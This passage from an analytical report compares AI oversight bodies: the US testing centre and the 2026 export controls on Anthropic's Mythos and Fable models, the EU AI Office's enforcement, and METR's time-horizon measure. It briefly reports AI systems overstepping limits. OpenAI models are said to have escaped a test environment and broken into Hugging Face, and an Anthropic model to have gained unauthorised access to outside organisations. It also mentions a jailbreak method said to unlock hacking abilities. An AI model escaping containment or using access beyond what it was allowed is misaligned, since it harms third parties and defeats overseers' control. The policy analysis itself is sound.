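Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected on 26 June. Budd (2026) called NIST's experts "a trusted resource" for AI companies and asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible. He accepted that the NSA should have a large part in testing, and wanted it to work with the centre. OpenAI had called for a stronger centre earlier that month. The centre was therefore well regarded by at least one large company and a senator from the president's party, but neither had much say over who ran AI policy that June.

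### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

On the day the Journal published its report, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 had few safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Fable 5, for general use, had much stronger ones. Two days later Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, to warn that users could "jailbreak" the models, or get round their safeguards. On the night of Friday 12 June, Lutnick imposed export controls on both.

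*They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports this sequence, and in it officials accused Anthropic of ignoring the risk and failing to honour the new order. The administration had already threatened controls a couple of weeks earlier, when it learned that Mythos had reached a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the company had withdrawn that access without needing a threat. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release.

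Lutnick's letter required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use the models. This included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged on, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lawyers found the legal basis surprising. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as exporting it. A bill then before Congress would have given it power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it had none. The letter relied partly on rules about foreign military intelligence in countries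 such as China and Russia, but it applied to every foreigner. This use of existing rules is what Hacker and his colleagues call conversion. A company that used Fable and had employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

The government's own testers had little to do with this. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in an AI policy publication, attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among people close to the president. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the models' abilities. His staff seem to have tested Fable or Mythos a few days before the models went offline, but the results had little apparent effect. The centre also had a marginal role when the government delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

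Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes the same hierarchy. Lutnick discussed access to advanced models on the sidelines of a G7 summit, and Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles dealt with the company's problems at a political level, while Fall held technical meetings in Washington.

The two sides disagreed about whether Fable could be used to unlock the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model, a question that a testing body could help settle. Fox Business reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to do this. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the method had only exposed routine defensive work. It said that several older and weaker models had found the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could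 demonstrate the one exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the method in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused harmless requests more often.

Researchers from the centre tested the safeguards before and after this change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The centre's public reports were on pause, so the public learned its view from the company it had tested. This was awkward for an independent evaluator, and outsiders could not check whether Anthropic had summarised the findings fairly.

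The controls did not last long. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners from the rules on Mythos. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the group at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. At the same time, and perhaps in return, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work beside the evaluators, and computing power for their tests. In its list of the offices it had worked with, Anthropic put the centre in brackets after the Commerce Department.

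### Publishing resumes, with one subject missing

The centre finished a study of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July and published it nine days later, five and a half weeks after the reported instruction to stop. According to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model was about as capable overall as an American model from December 2025, and its hacking skills matched those of one from February 2026.

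On 23 July the centre published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) jointly with the British institute. The testers had Moonshot's new model try a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. NIST's list of the centre's output now also covers Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, and includes new draft guides on testing and incident handling.

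These reports could be consistent with the Journal's story for several reasons. The officials had ordered a pause while they implemented the June order, and that pause may have ended. They may also have made an exception for Chinese models, since a report on a rival's product reveals no American company's secrets. Budd's letter came three weeks before the first new report and might have helped, though nothing shows that it did. The published list cannot show which explanation is right, because even before June, the centre's reports on individual models since 2025 had been about Chinese ones. The list could look much the same if a ban on publishing about American models were still in force.

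The new assessments differ from the older ones in one respect, their coverage of Communist Party talking points. Under America's AI Action Plan, the administration's main policy document on AI, the centre was to study whether Chinese models repeated these talking points and publish the results "as appropriate". The report on Kimi K2 Thinking included such results. The main findings on GLM-5.2 did not, and the joint report on Kimi K3 dealt only with hacking. In a letter to Lutnick on 13 August, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China asked why the centre had stopped publishing such findings and why it had removed information about its agreements with AI companies (Khanna, 2026). Transformer had reported that the Commerce Department took the May announcement off its website without explanation.

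The missing censorship results could be a case of drift, since the written instruction was still in force and no one has produced an order to ignore it. But the gap had lasted only a few weeks when Khanna wrote, and the words "as appropriate" gave officials wide discretion. Officials could also have chosen subjects by urgency, since in the summer of 2026 a Chinese model that could break into a network was probably a more pressing concern than one that repeated propaganda.

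### The plan to move officials to the White House

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate AI policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Vice-President JD Vance and Bessent would also be members. Eight days later the news site The Information reported that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the government made AI decisions.

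In the same report, summarised in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), a senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier, which would be around April, to manage the centre with him. If so, the White House had a formal share in running it before the pause in publishing. This would explain why Cairncross could give the instruction, and why Budd addressed his complaint to Kratsios and Cairncross and only copied in Lutnick.

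Cairncross left the government in November. Matishak (2026) reported in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* that the president's staff had pushed for his departure. Three days later, Clayton took over the cyber office as well, on an interim basis, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*. The plan to bring the testers closer to power thus lost one of its two supervisors within six weeks, whether or not any staff had moved by then.

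### Did alarm about Mythos revive the centre?

The administration had downplayed the office in 2025, but in May 2026 it signed new agreements with three large companies. Fall spoke of "a critical moment", and Axios called the announcement "a sharp change" from the White House's earlier preference for rapid innovation without guardrails. The announcement came a day after reports that the president was considering more oversight of AI models, and about a month after Anthropic first showed Mythos to selected users. Mythos may have prompted the change.

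Several dates count against this account. The centre's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic dated from 2024, and its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking from 2025. It could hardly have completed all of its more than 40 evaluations in the few weeks since Mythos appeared, so most of them must have come earlier. According to the May announcement, the new agreements built on existing partnerships, which the centre had renegotiated to match Lutnick's directions and the Action Plan, both from the summer of 2025. The office had kept working, and Mythos mostly gave politicians a reason to notice it.

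Mythos also brought the centre competitors. Within a month of the May agreements, the executive order put more powerful agencies in charge of measuring hacking skills, and the pause and the export controls followed within ten days. Alarm had made testing more important, and people with better access to the president then wanted to control it. If the centre had a revival, it lasted from early May to early June.

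The theory of reputation does not easily explain this pattern. Carpenter's work on the FDA suggests that an office with admired experts and bipartisan support could resist being pushed aside. Transformer reports that the centre's technical staff were among the strongest in Washington. They included Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who once led OpenAI's research on keeping models under human control. But the FDA had decades of public recognition and a statute that required companies to come to it, whereas few voters have heard of the centre and no law obliges anyone to act on its results.

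The centre's mission text calls it industry's "primary point of contact" on testing, but when Amazon's chief executive, Jassy, was worried about a frontier model, he called the Treasury. The executive order issued nine days earlier had made Treasury Secretary Bessent one of three officials in charge of measuring models' hacking skills, which gave Jassy a reason to choose him, and a source told Axios that companies trusted him as "a sober actor". The centre's mission text did not change, and there is no sign that anyone told Amazon to go to the Treasury instead. This is probably the closest thing to drift in the centre's history, though the order explains part of it. It is also only one case, and a chief executive with an urgent problem would often prefer a cabinet secretary to the head of a small office.

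### Money, staff and the bills in Congress

The centre has a budget of about $15 million this year, according to Transformer. Congress approved $10 million, and the rest is half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government fund for modernising technology. The British institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff, although most of the leading developers outside China are American.

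The difference may show in the results. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. This is imperfect evidence of how much each body discovered, because a company might leave out findings that the centre gave it in confidence. The published record still affects reputation, since outside experts can only credit findings they can see. Later in the year, when the White House asked companies to withhold models from British testers, it was protecting first access for American agencies that had published much less than the British institute.

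Two bills would change the centre's position, and neither had passed when Transformer described them in July.

- The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre's present duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. The House science committee worked through the text in the last week of June. The bill also asks for a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and have more powers.
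- The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million. It would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and give it the job of licensing private auditors. Frontier developers would need a licensed auditor, though they would not have to follow the auditor's advice.

Supporters of the first bill had wanted more than $20 million, but a House rule barred them from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. The sponsors of the second had not formally introduced it. Most Democrats objected to a section that would have overridden state laws on AI, and the sponsors were trying to pass other parts separately. Any bill that has not passed lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027. The mission text on NIST's website still does not refer to any statute.

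### Political control or insulation

The White House had a reasonable argument for moving the officials. Whether to restrict a model with dangerous abilities is a national security decision, and voters can hold a president responsible for it, but not a team of scientists. British MPs took a similar view of their own institute. In June the people who made the decision had few technical experts near them. Putting the testers in the same building might have got their findings to Bessent before Lutnick signed the letter. Keeping some results secret also makes sense, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into software could help an attacker.

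The events of 2026 support the other side. The centre lost one director within days, apparently because of a former employer, and a second within three months. Officials silenced it for at least several weeks while the country was arguing about the subject it knew best. A tester who works for the people negotiating with AI companies may also feel pressure to produce findings that suit the negotiation. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, told Transformer that the smaller bill would let the centre do what it already does "a little bit better". According to the article, a secure legal position would also help the centre attract talent and make it harder for a hostile administration to get rid of it.

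Moving the centre out of NIST might also ease a different conflict of interest. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, and a test that delays an American product works against that aim. Some members of the House science committee have discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, which has supercomputers and national security experience, or to the departments that handle defence and diplomacy. Each of these departments also has its own interests in what a test finds.

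A statute would solve less than its supporters hope. It could protect the centre's existence and budget, and it might have made the pause in publishing harder to order, but it would not have made Lutnick or Bessent ask the centre's opinion in June. A requirement to obtain the centre's assessment before restricting a model, and to publish a summary afterwards, would come closer to fixing that problem while leaving the decision with politicians. Neither bill, as Transformer describes it, includes such a requirement.

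### The five questions

Nearly every change at the centre was ordered. A commerce secretary gave it a new mission in 2025, a president moved part of its field to other agencies in 2026, and an order on wording gave it its third name. The 2025 change of direction resembles coalitional drift, except that the new administration acted openly, because no statute stood in its way and it had little need for hints. The missing work on censorship and part of the loss of the contact role may be drift in the narrower sense, and both are recent.

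| Question | New mission and names, 2025–26 | Loss of influence, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What did the founding text set the body up to do? | Develop standards and tests for safe AI | Under the 2025 text, serve as industry's main contact in government and lead unclassified testing |
| What did it later do? | Continued to test American models and published reports on Chinese ones | Continued to test, while others decided what to do about Mythos and Fable |
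| Which audience wanted the change? | An administration that associated "safety" with censorship and regulation | Treasury and White House officials, against the wishes of OpenAI and members of both parties in Congress |
| Did anyone with authority order it? | Yes: Lutnick in 2025, and Trump's order on wording in 2026 | Mostly: the June order and the pause were instructions, but there is no sign that anyone told Amazon to bypass the centre |
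| Which rival explanation fits? | A change of president | Rivalry between officials, a small budget and a sudden rise in AI's hacking ability |

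## The EU AI Office: a body whose duties are set in law

The European Union's AI Office has a firmer charter than the British institute, which a minister redirected by letter, or the American centre, which was redirected by press release. The Office's main duties come from the AI Act, a 2024 law that can be amended only by the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. So far the law has made changes to those duties slow and public. But it leaves the Office and its superiors free to decide how hard to press companies, and the Office's strongest powers date only from August 2026.

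### Enforcement and promotion in one founding text

The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, whereas the European Food Safety Authority is a separate agency. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) places the Office inside the Commission's technology department and under that department's annual management plan. The Commission acted before legislators had formally adopted the AI Act so that preparations could begin at once. It staffed the Office mainly with the department's existing officials and paid for other staff from an existing digital programme.

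The decision gives the Office three broad kinds of work.

- General-purpose models: it develops tests of what they can do, watches for unforeseen risks, investigates possible breaches and helps the Commission prepare decisions.
- National authorities: it helps them apply the Act in the same way everywhere, and runs the secretariat of the AI Board, on which the member states sit.
- Use of AI: it supports the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and works with start-ups, for the sake of competitiveness and growth.

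The decision lists enforcement and promotion in the same article and ranks neither above the other. An official who spends the week helping start-ups is therefore doing chartered work. Promotion would count as drift only if it displaced enforcement for a long time without anyone ordering the change.

The Office's structure reflects both jobs. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units. Only two, "AI Safety" and "Regulation and Compliance", are named after supervision. EUbusiness describes three of the others as funding research, encouraging companies to take up AI and applying it to problems such as cancer diagnosis. When the AI Board met on 18 November 2026, the opening remarks covered an innovation month and a summit on adopting AI, and the EU's special envoy for industrial AI presented his plans. The members also discussed prohibited practices and market surveillance,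 according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

The AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold for these models at 10²³ computing operations in training plus the ability to generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Developers must document their models, summarise the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale dangers to health, safety, fundamental rights or society.

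These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists these as the powers to demand documents, evaluate models and obtain access to them, order corrections, and impose fines. Legislators wrote the gap into the Act, so the lack of penalties in that year is not evidence that the Office was lenient.

### The code of practice

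The Act's duties on systemic risk are general, and a code of practice turns them into steps a company can follow. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies. The founding decision had given the Office the job of "encouraging and facilitating" such codes.

The Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. Starting in September 2024, nearly 1,000 participants joined, including AI developers, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups. The experts published drafts in November, December and March, and the final code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline.

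The code narrowed between its second and third drafts. The second required every developer of a leading model to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, while the third moved this to a list of additional risks for developers to consider where relevant. Assessment stayed compulsory for four risks: cyber-attacks; chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Civil society groups protested that the protection of fundamental rights had become optional. The final code kept the four, though it also requires signatories to look for others.

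Britain's science secretary had removed bias from his institute's work weeks before the third draft. In Brussels, a panel of experts made the choice after rounds of written comments, and no legislator voted on it. The Act still counts harm to fundamental rights as a systemic risk. The change may be a case of drift, though the experts could argue that a code has to focus on dangers from the most capable models, and that other parts of the Act deal with discrimination in hiring or lending.

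OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the whole code. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the copyright provisions overreach. Copyright holders thought those provisions were too weak, and two groups that monitor lobbying complained that developers had better access to the drafters than anyone else.

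According to officials in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant providers have signed the code and are implementing it. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives a figure of more than 180 organisations for a separate code on labelling AI-generated content.

### What legislators changed

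By the summer of 2025 the Commission was under strong pressure to postpone the Act. In July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, answered that there would be no pause and no grace period.

On 19 November the Commission nevertheless proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws that included a delay to part of the AI Act. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the AI amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. Six days later, most rules for high-risk AI (systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring or medical devices) would have started to apply. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), relaxed some duties and tightened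 others.

| Subject | AI Act as adopted in 2024 | After the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI | Rules apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into regulated products | December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it |
| Sexual images made without consent, and child abuse material | No specific ban on systems that generate them | Ban from 2 December 2026 |
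| AI systems built on the same company's model | The Office can supervise them | The Office alone supervises most of them, including those from sister companies |
| AI within the largest online platforms and search engines | Mainly national authorities | The Office alone |
| The Office's resources | No specific promise | "Adequate resources", subject to the EU budget |

For the systems it now supervises, the Office can enter business premises, copy records, seal rooms and impose daily penalties. If a national authority asks it to investigate one of these systems, the Office must say within four months whether it will act. According to *Lawfare*'s "How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?", written while the bill was still under negotiation, the delay to the high-risk rules does not affect the Office's powers over general-purpose models.

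The omnibus's stated reason for the delay is that the technical standards were late, and so were the national bodies that would apply them. There is evidence that the national bodies were late, since by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would act as their contact point, though the deadline had been the previous August. Without the delay, companies would have had to follow rules without agreed standards, and in many countries without a known supervisor. But industry had asked for a delay months before the Commission proposed one, so lobbying probably helped turn an administrative problem into a change in the law.

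Unlike most campaigners who criticise the result, Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act regulates too much. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly bought time. Her criticism has some merit, since the high-risk rules will still take effect. The omnibus also increased supervision of the companies that train frontier models.

All of these changes went through a formal legislative process that took eight months and required a vote in Parliament. Anyone can compare the old and new texts line by line.

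### What the Office has done with its powers

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, notes that the Commission gained the power to investigate developers, order corrections and fine them only on 2 August. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post and urged the Office to use its powers more actively.

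The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler), a lawyer who represents model developers recalls that supervision had until then been "very cooperative". The Office had also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

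More than 30 developers received requests, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). Some questions were about the safety of advanced models, and others were about copyright. The copyright questions went especially to developers that had not joined voluntary talks with the Office or had not published summaries of their training data.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the omnibus's rules for AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading reply, but it must answer a request made by formal decision. If the Office draws the same distinction for models, it began with the milder kind of request.

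On 11 September Regnier told reporters that it was "high time" for developers to "get their house in order". In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) quotes him as adding that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to mention a recall in connection with particular incidents.

In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, disclosed that the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use their models. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). One of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

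In November the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month. After four months, the Office had sent several rounds of questions but had not opened a formal case against a model developer or imposed a fine.

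The Commission had gone further against one AI product under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms and which the Commission had already been enforcing for several years. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into the social network X over its Grok tool, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform.

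### Is the Office being soft?

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted and that the Commission worked too slowly for AI. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports his criticism alongside a New York Times article that found fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation. In November, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, the removal of models from the market.

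The Commission denies that it is holding back. "The AI Act is fully enforced," Regnier said in September. "It's not just a set of rules on paper anymore." Virkkunen said in October that the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps" to make companies comply. Officials can also point out that they sent their first requests in August, when much of Brussels is on holiday, within three weeks of gaining the power to do so.

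The AI Office also has a legal reason for caution, because the Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies. A regulator that fined a company in its first case and then lost in court would damage its authority for years, so it makes sense to establish the facts first.

The Office used its discretion when it made a mild first request, spent time on voluntary documents and gave attention to copyright. These choices could reflect softness, but a careful regulator building a case might have made the same ones. If the replies to its request reveal clear breaches and the Office is still only sending questions a year from now, the charge of softness will be much harder to rebut.

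Public pressure explains some of the timing and tone. Regnier gave his warning in reply to a journalist's question about OpenAI. Like the Israeli banking supervisor after the 2011 protests, the Commission has so far changed its language faster than its formal measures. But the first round went to more than 30 developers and covered copyright, so it can't have been only a response to the hacking scandal. The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic clearly were a response to it, though any competent supervisor would have asked them without press interest.

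### What the Office may lack the staff to do

In a reply to a member of Parliament, Virkkunen said that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency also supports the department. Other counts are lower: the Office's web page lists more than 125 staff, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the safety unit at 36 just before its powers began. The figures may differ because they come from different months. By any of these counts, fewer than a third of the staff work in the unit that examines frontier models. Britain's institute, which has no power to compel anyone, employs more than twice as many technical people.

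Pour Demain, a think tank, judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise models by 2030. Eight think tanks made the same request in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). AI Founders expects the current team of 36 officials to follow up complaints rather than check companies systematically until it reaches half of the requested 160.

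It is hard to name a duty that the Office has failed to perform because it lacks staff. The Act gives it powers to evaluate models but does not say how many evaluations it must carry out, and sending questions takes far fewer experts than testing a frontier model. Verification is the weak point. The November letter to EU leaders objected that the most demanding obligations rest on what developers declare about themselves, such as how much computing power they used or how their tests turned out. If the Office cannot check those declarations, it will depend on them, even though the law allows it to evaluate the models itself. Reports of its first four months describe it sending questions to companies but mention no tests of their models.

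If the AI Office continued to rely on companies' statements, this would resemble drift, because a body chartered to investigate would in practice be collecting those statements instead. The cause, though, would be a lack of money. Under the omnibus, the Office is promised adequate resources, but the annual budget determines the amount.

### How far a statute prevents drift

The Act has protected the Office's duties from the sudden changes that ministers made in London and Washington, though it has done less to settle whose wishes the Office follows day to day. Parliament and the Council wrote the Act, but the Office's staff report to the Commission, which also promotes European industry and negotiates with the United States. The New York Times found that von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to regulate AI more firmly, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm.

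If a commissioner asked the Office to slow its work during a trade negotiation, staff who complied would be following an order that legislators had not given and might never hear about. No such request is publicly known. An independent agency could refuse more easily, but it would be less answerable to elected politicians.

| Question | The omnibus, 2025–26 | Enforcement since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
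| What did the founding text set the body up to do? | Oversee general-purpose models, support national authorities and encourage the use of AI | Investigate developers, evaluate models and help the Commission to correct or fine |
| What did it later do? | Gained sole supervision of many AI systems, while the high-risk rules moved to 2027 and 2028 | Sent requests to more than 30 developers and further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, with no formal case by early December |
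| Which audience wanted the change? | Industry wanted the delay | Some members of Parliament and campaigners want firmer action, while companies and some governments worry about competitiveness |
| Did anyone with authority order it? | Yes: Parliament and the Council | No known order sets the pace, which the Office and the Commission decide |
| Which rival explanation fits? | Late standards and unprepared national authorities | New powers, a small safety unit and doubt about whether the Act covers tests before release |

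## METR: a safety evaluator known for one chart

The EU AI Office gets some of its technical advice on loss of control from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter"), an American non-profit that tests frontier models, reviews AI companies' safety work and publishes what it finds. No legislature created METR and no minister can redirect it, so its own statement of purpose is the closest thing it has to a charter. It is best known for a chart of how quickly AI is improving, which investors and forecasters now use for their own purposes.

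### From testing team to independent body

METR started as ARC Evals, the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems acting as people intend. According to METR's list of its research, the team described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. Its first public report, in July, set out a way to assess whether AI agents (models that use tools and work through tasks in many steps) could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles. The team announced its departure from the centre that September and took its present name on 4 December, according to METR's *Updates*.

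EA Forum's *METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research)* quotes an early statement from the organisation's website, which said METR worked on "assessing whether cutting-edge AI systems could pose catastrophic risks to society", so that humanity would be informed before it developed transformative AI. Today METR describes a narrower danger. It says it studies the most advanced agents to understand "whether their developers are on track to lose control of them". Its mission now also covers a wider range of evidence, including how well companies' precautions work.

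METR says its research has historically focused on what agents can do. More recently, it has also studied whether they might act in ways no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain this. By its own account, METR has been moving beyond measuring capabilities in the same period that a capability chart made it famous.

### How to read a time horizon

The chart plots the time horizon, a measure METR introduced in March 2025. A percentage score on a test is hard to relate to real work, so METR estimates the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure.

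1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on experts' estimates.
2. An agent built on the model attempts each task six times. Staff check the runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length, measured on a logarithmic scale.
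4. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the fitted curve for a model is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + t/4)

where t is the task's length in hours and p is the chance of success. The model then completes 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, 67 per cent of two-hour tasks, 50 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks. Its 50 per cent horizon is four hours and its 80 per cent horizon is one hour. If a better model has the same curve with 8 in place of 4, its horizon is twice as long, but its success on one-hour tasks rises only from 80 to 89 per cent.

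GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but it didn't necessarily have an even chance of completing each task near that length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The measure leaves out a lot. It does not show how long an agent can work alone, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results a computer can score. The people METR timed were also new to each task, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new employee than for an experienced colleague.

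Results also differ widely between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar rates of improvement in several other areas, but horizons could be far shorter. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026), one of the original study's main authors, estimated that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. He put one model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

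A time horizon does not indicate whether a model would try to do harm or whether its developer could stop it, which is its largest omission for a safety evaluator.

### A chart with many users

METR encouraged people to draw large conclusions from the trend. The horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years, and METR wrote in its launch post, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), that if this continued to the end of the decade, AI systems would be able to carry out month-long projects on their own.

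Forecasters have used METR's measure to predict AI progress. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The same article quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who said it introduced many people to the case that AI would matter greatly. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, from August 2025, Greenblatt used METR's doubling times to revise his forecast of when very capable AI would arrive. He has since joined METR's staff.

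The press and investors then took an interest in the chart. In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported that on some days the whole tech world seemed to be waiting for the latest update to one graph. In April, the New York Times published a profile of METR by Kevin Roose. The summary in Ben's Bites' *A look at the AI nonprofit METR* calls the chart "an industrywide obsession" and says Wall Street investors use it. The chart has reached officials too. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an AI policy explainer, describes it as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of research on AI's capabilities and risks.

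METR also drew attention with a randomised trial, published on 10 July 2025, in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they used AI tools. Of the 23 items of press coverage listed on METR's homepage, ten date from 10 to 21 July. METR publicised the result even though it was awkward for anyone who read the chart as a forecast of mass automation.

### Corrections, warnings and the measurement problem

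In January 2026 Kwa warned that many people overstated the chart's precision and drew conclusions that the evidence did not fully support. METR had estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about four hours and 49 minutes, but the plausible range ran from under two hours to more than 20. Kwa did not know whether the true figure was three and a half hours or six and a half. He also objected to delegating work to an AI on the basis of a 50 per cent horizon, since some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time.

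METR has revised its figures more than once. In January 2026, a new version of its time-horizon test with more tasks cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from about 165 days to 131 (METR, 2026). In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to about 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In May, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

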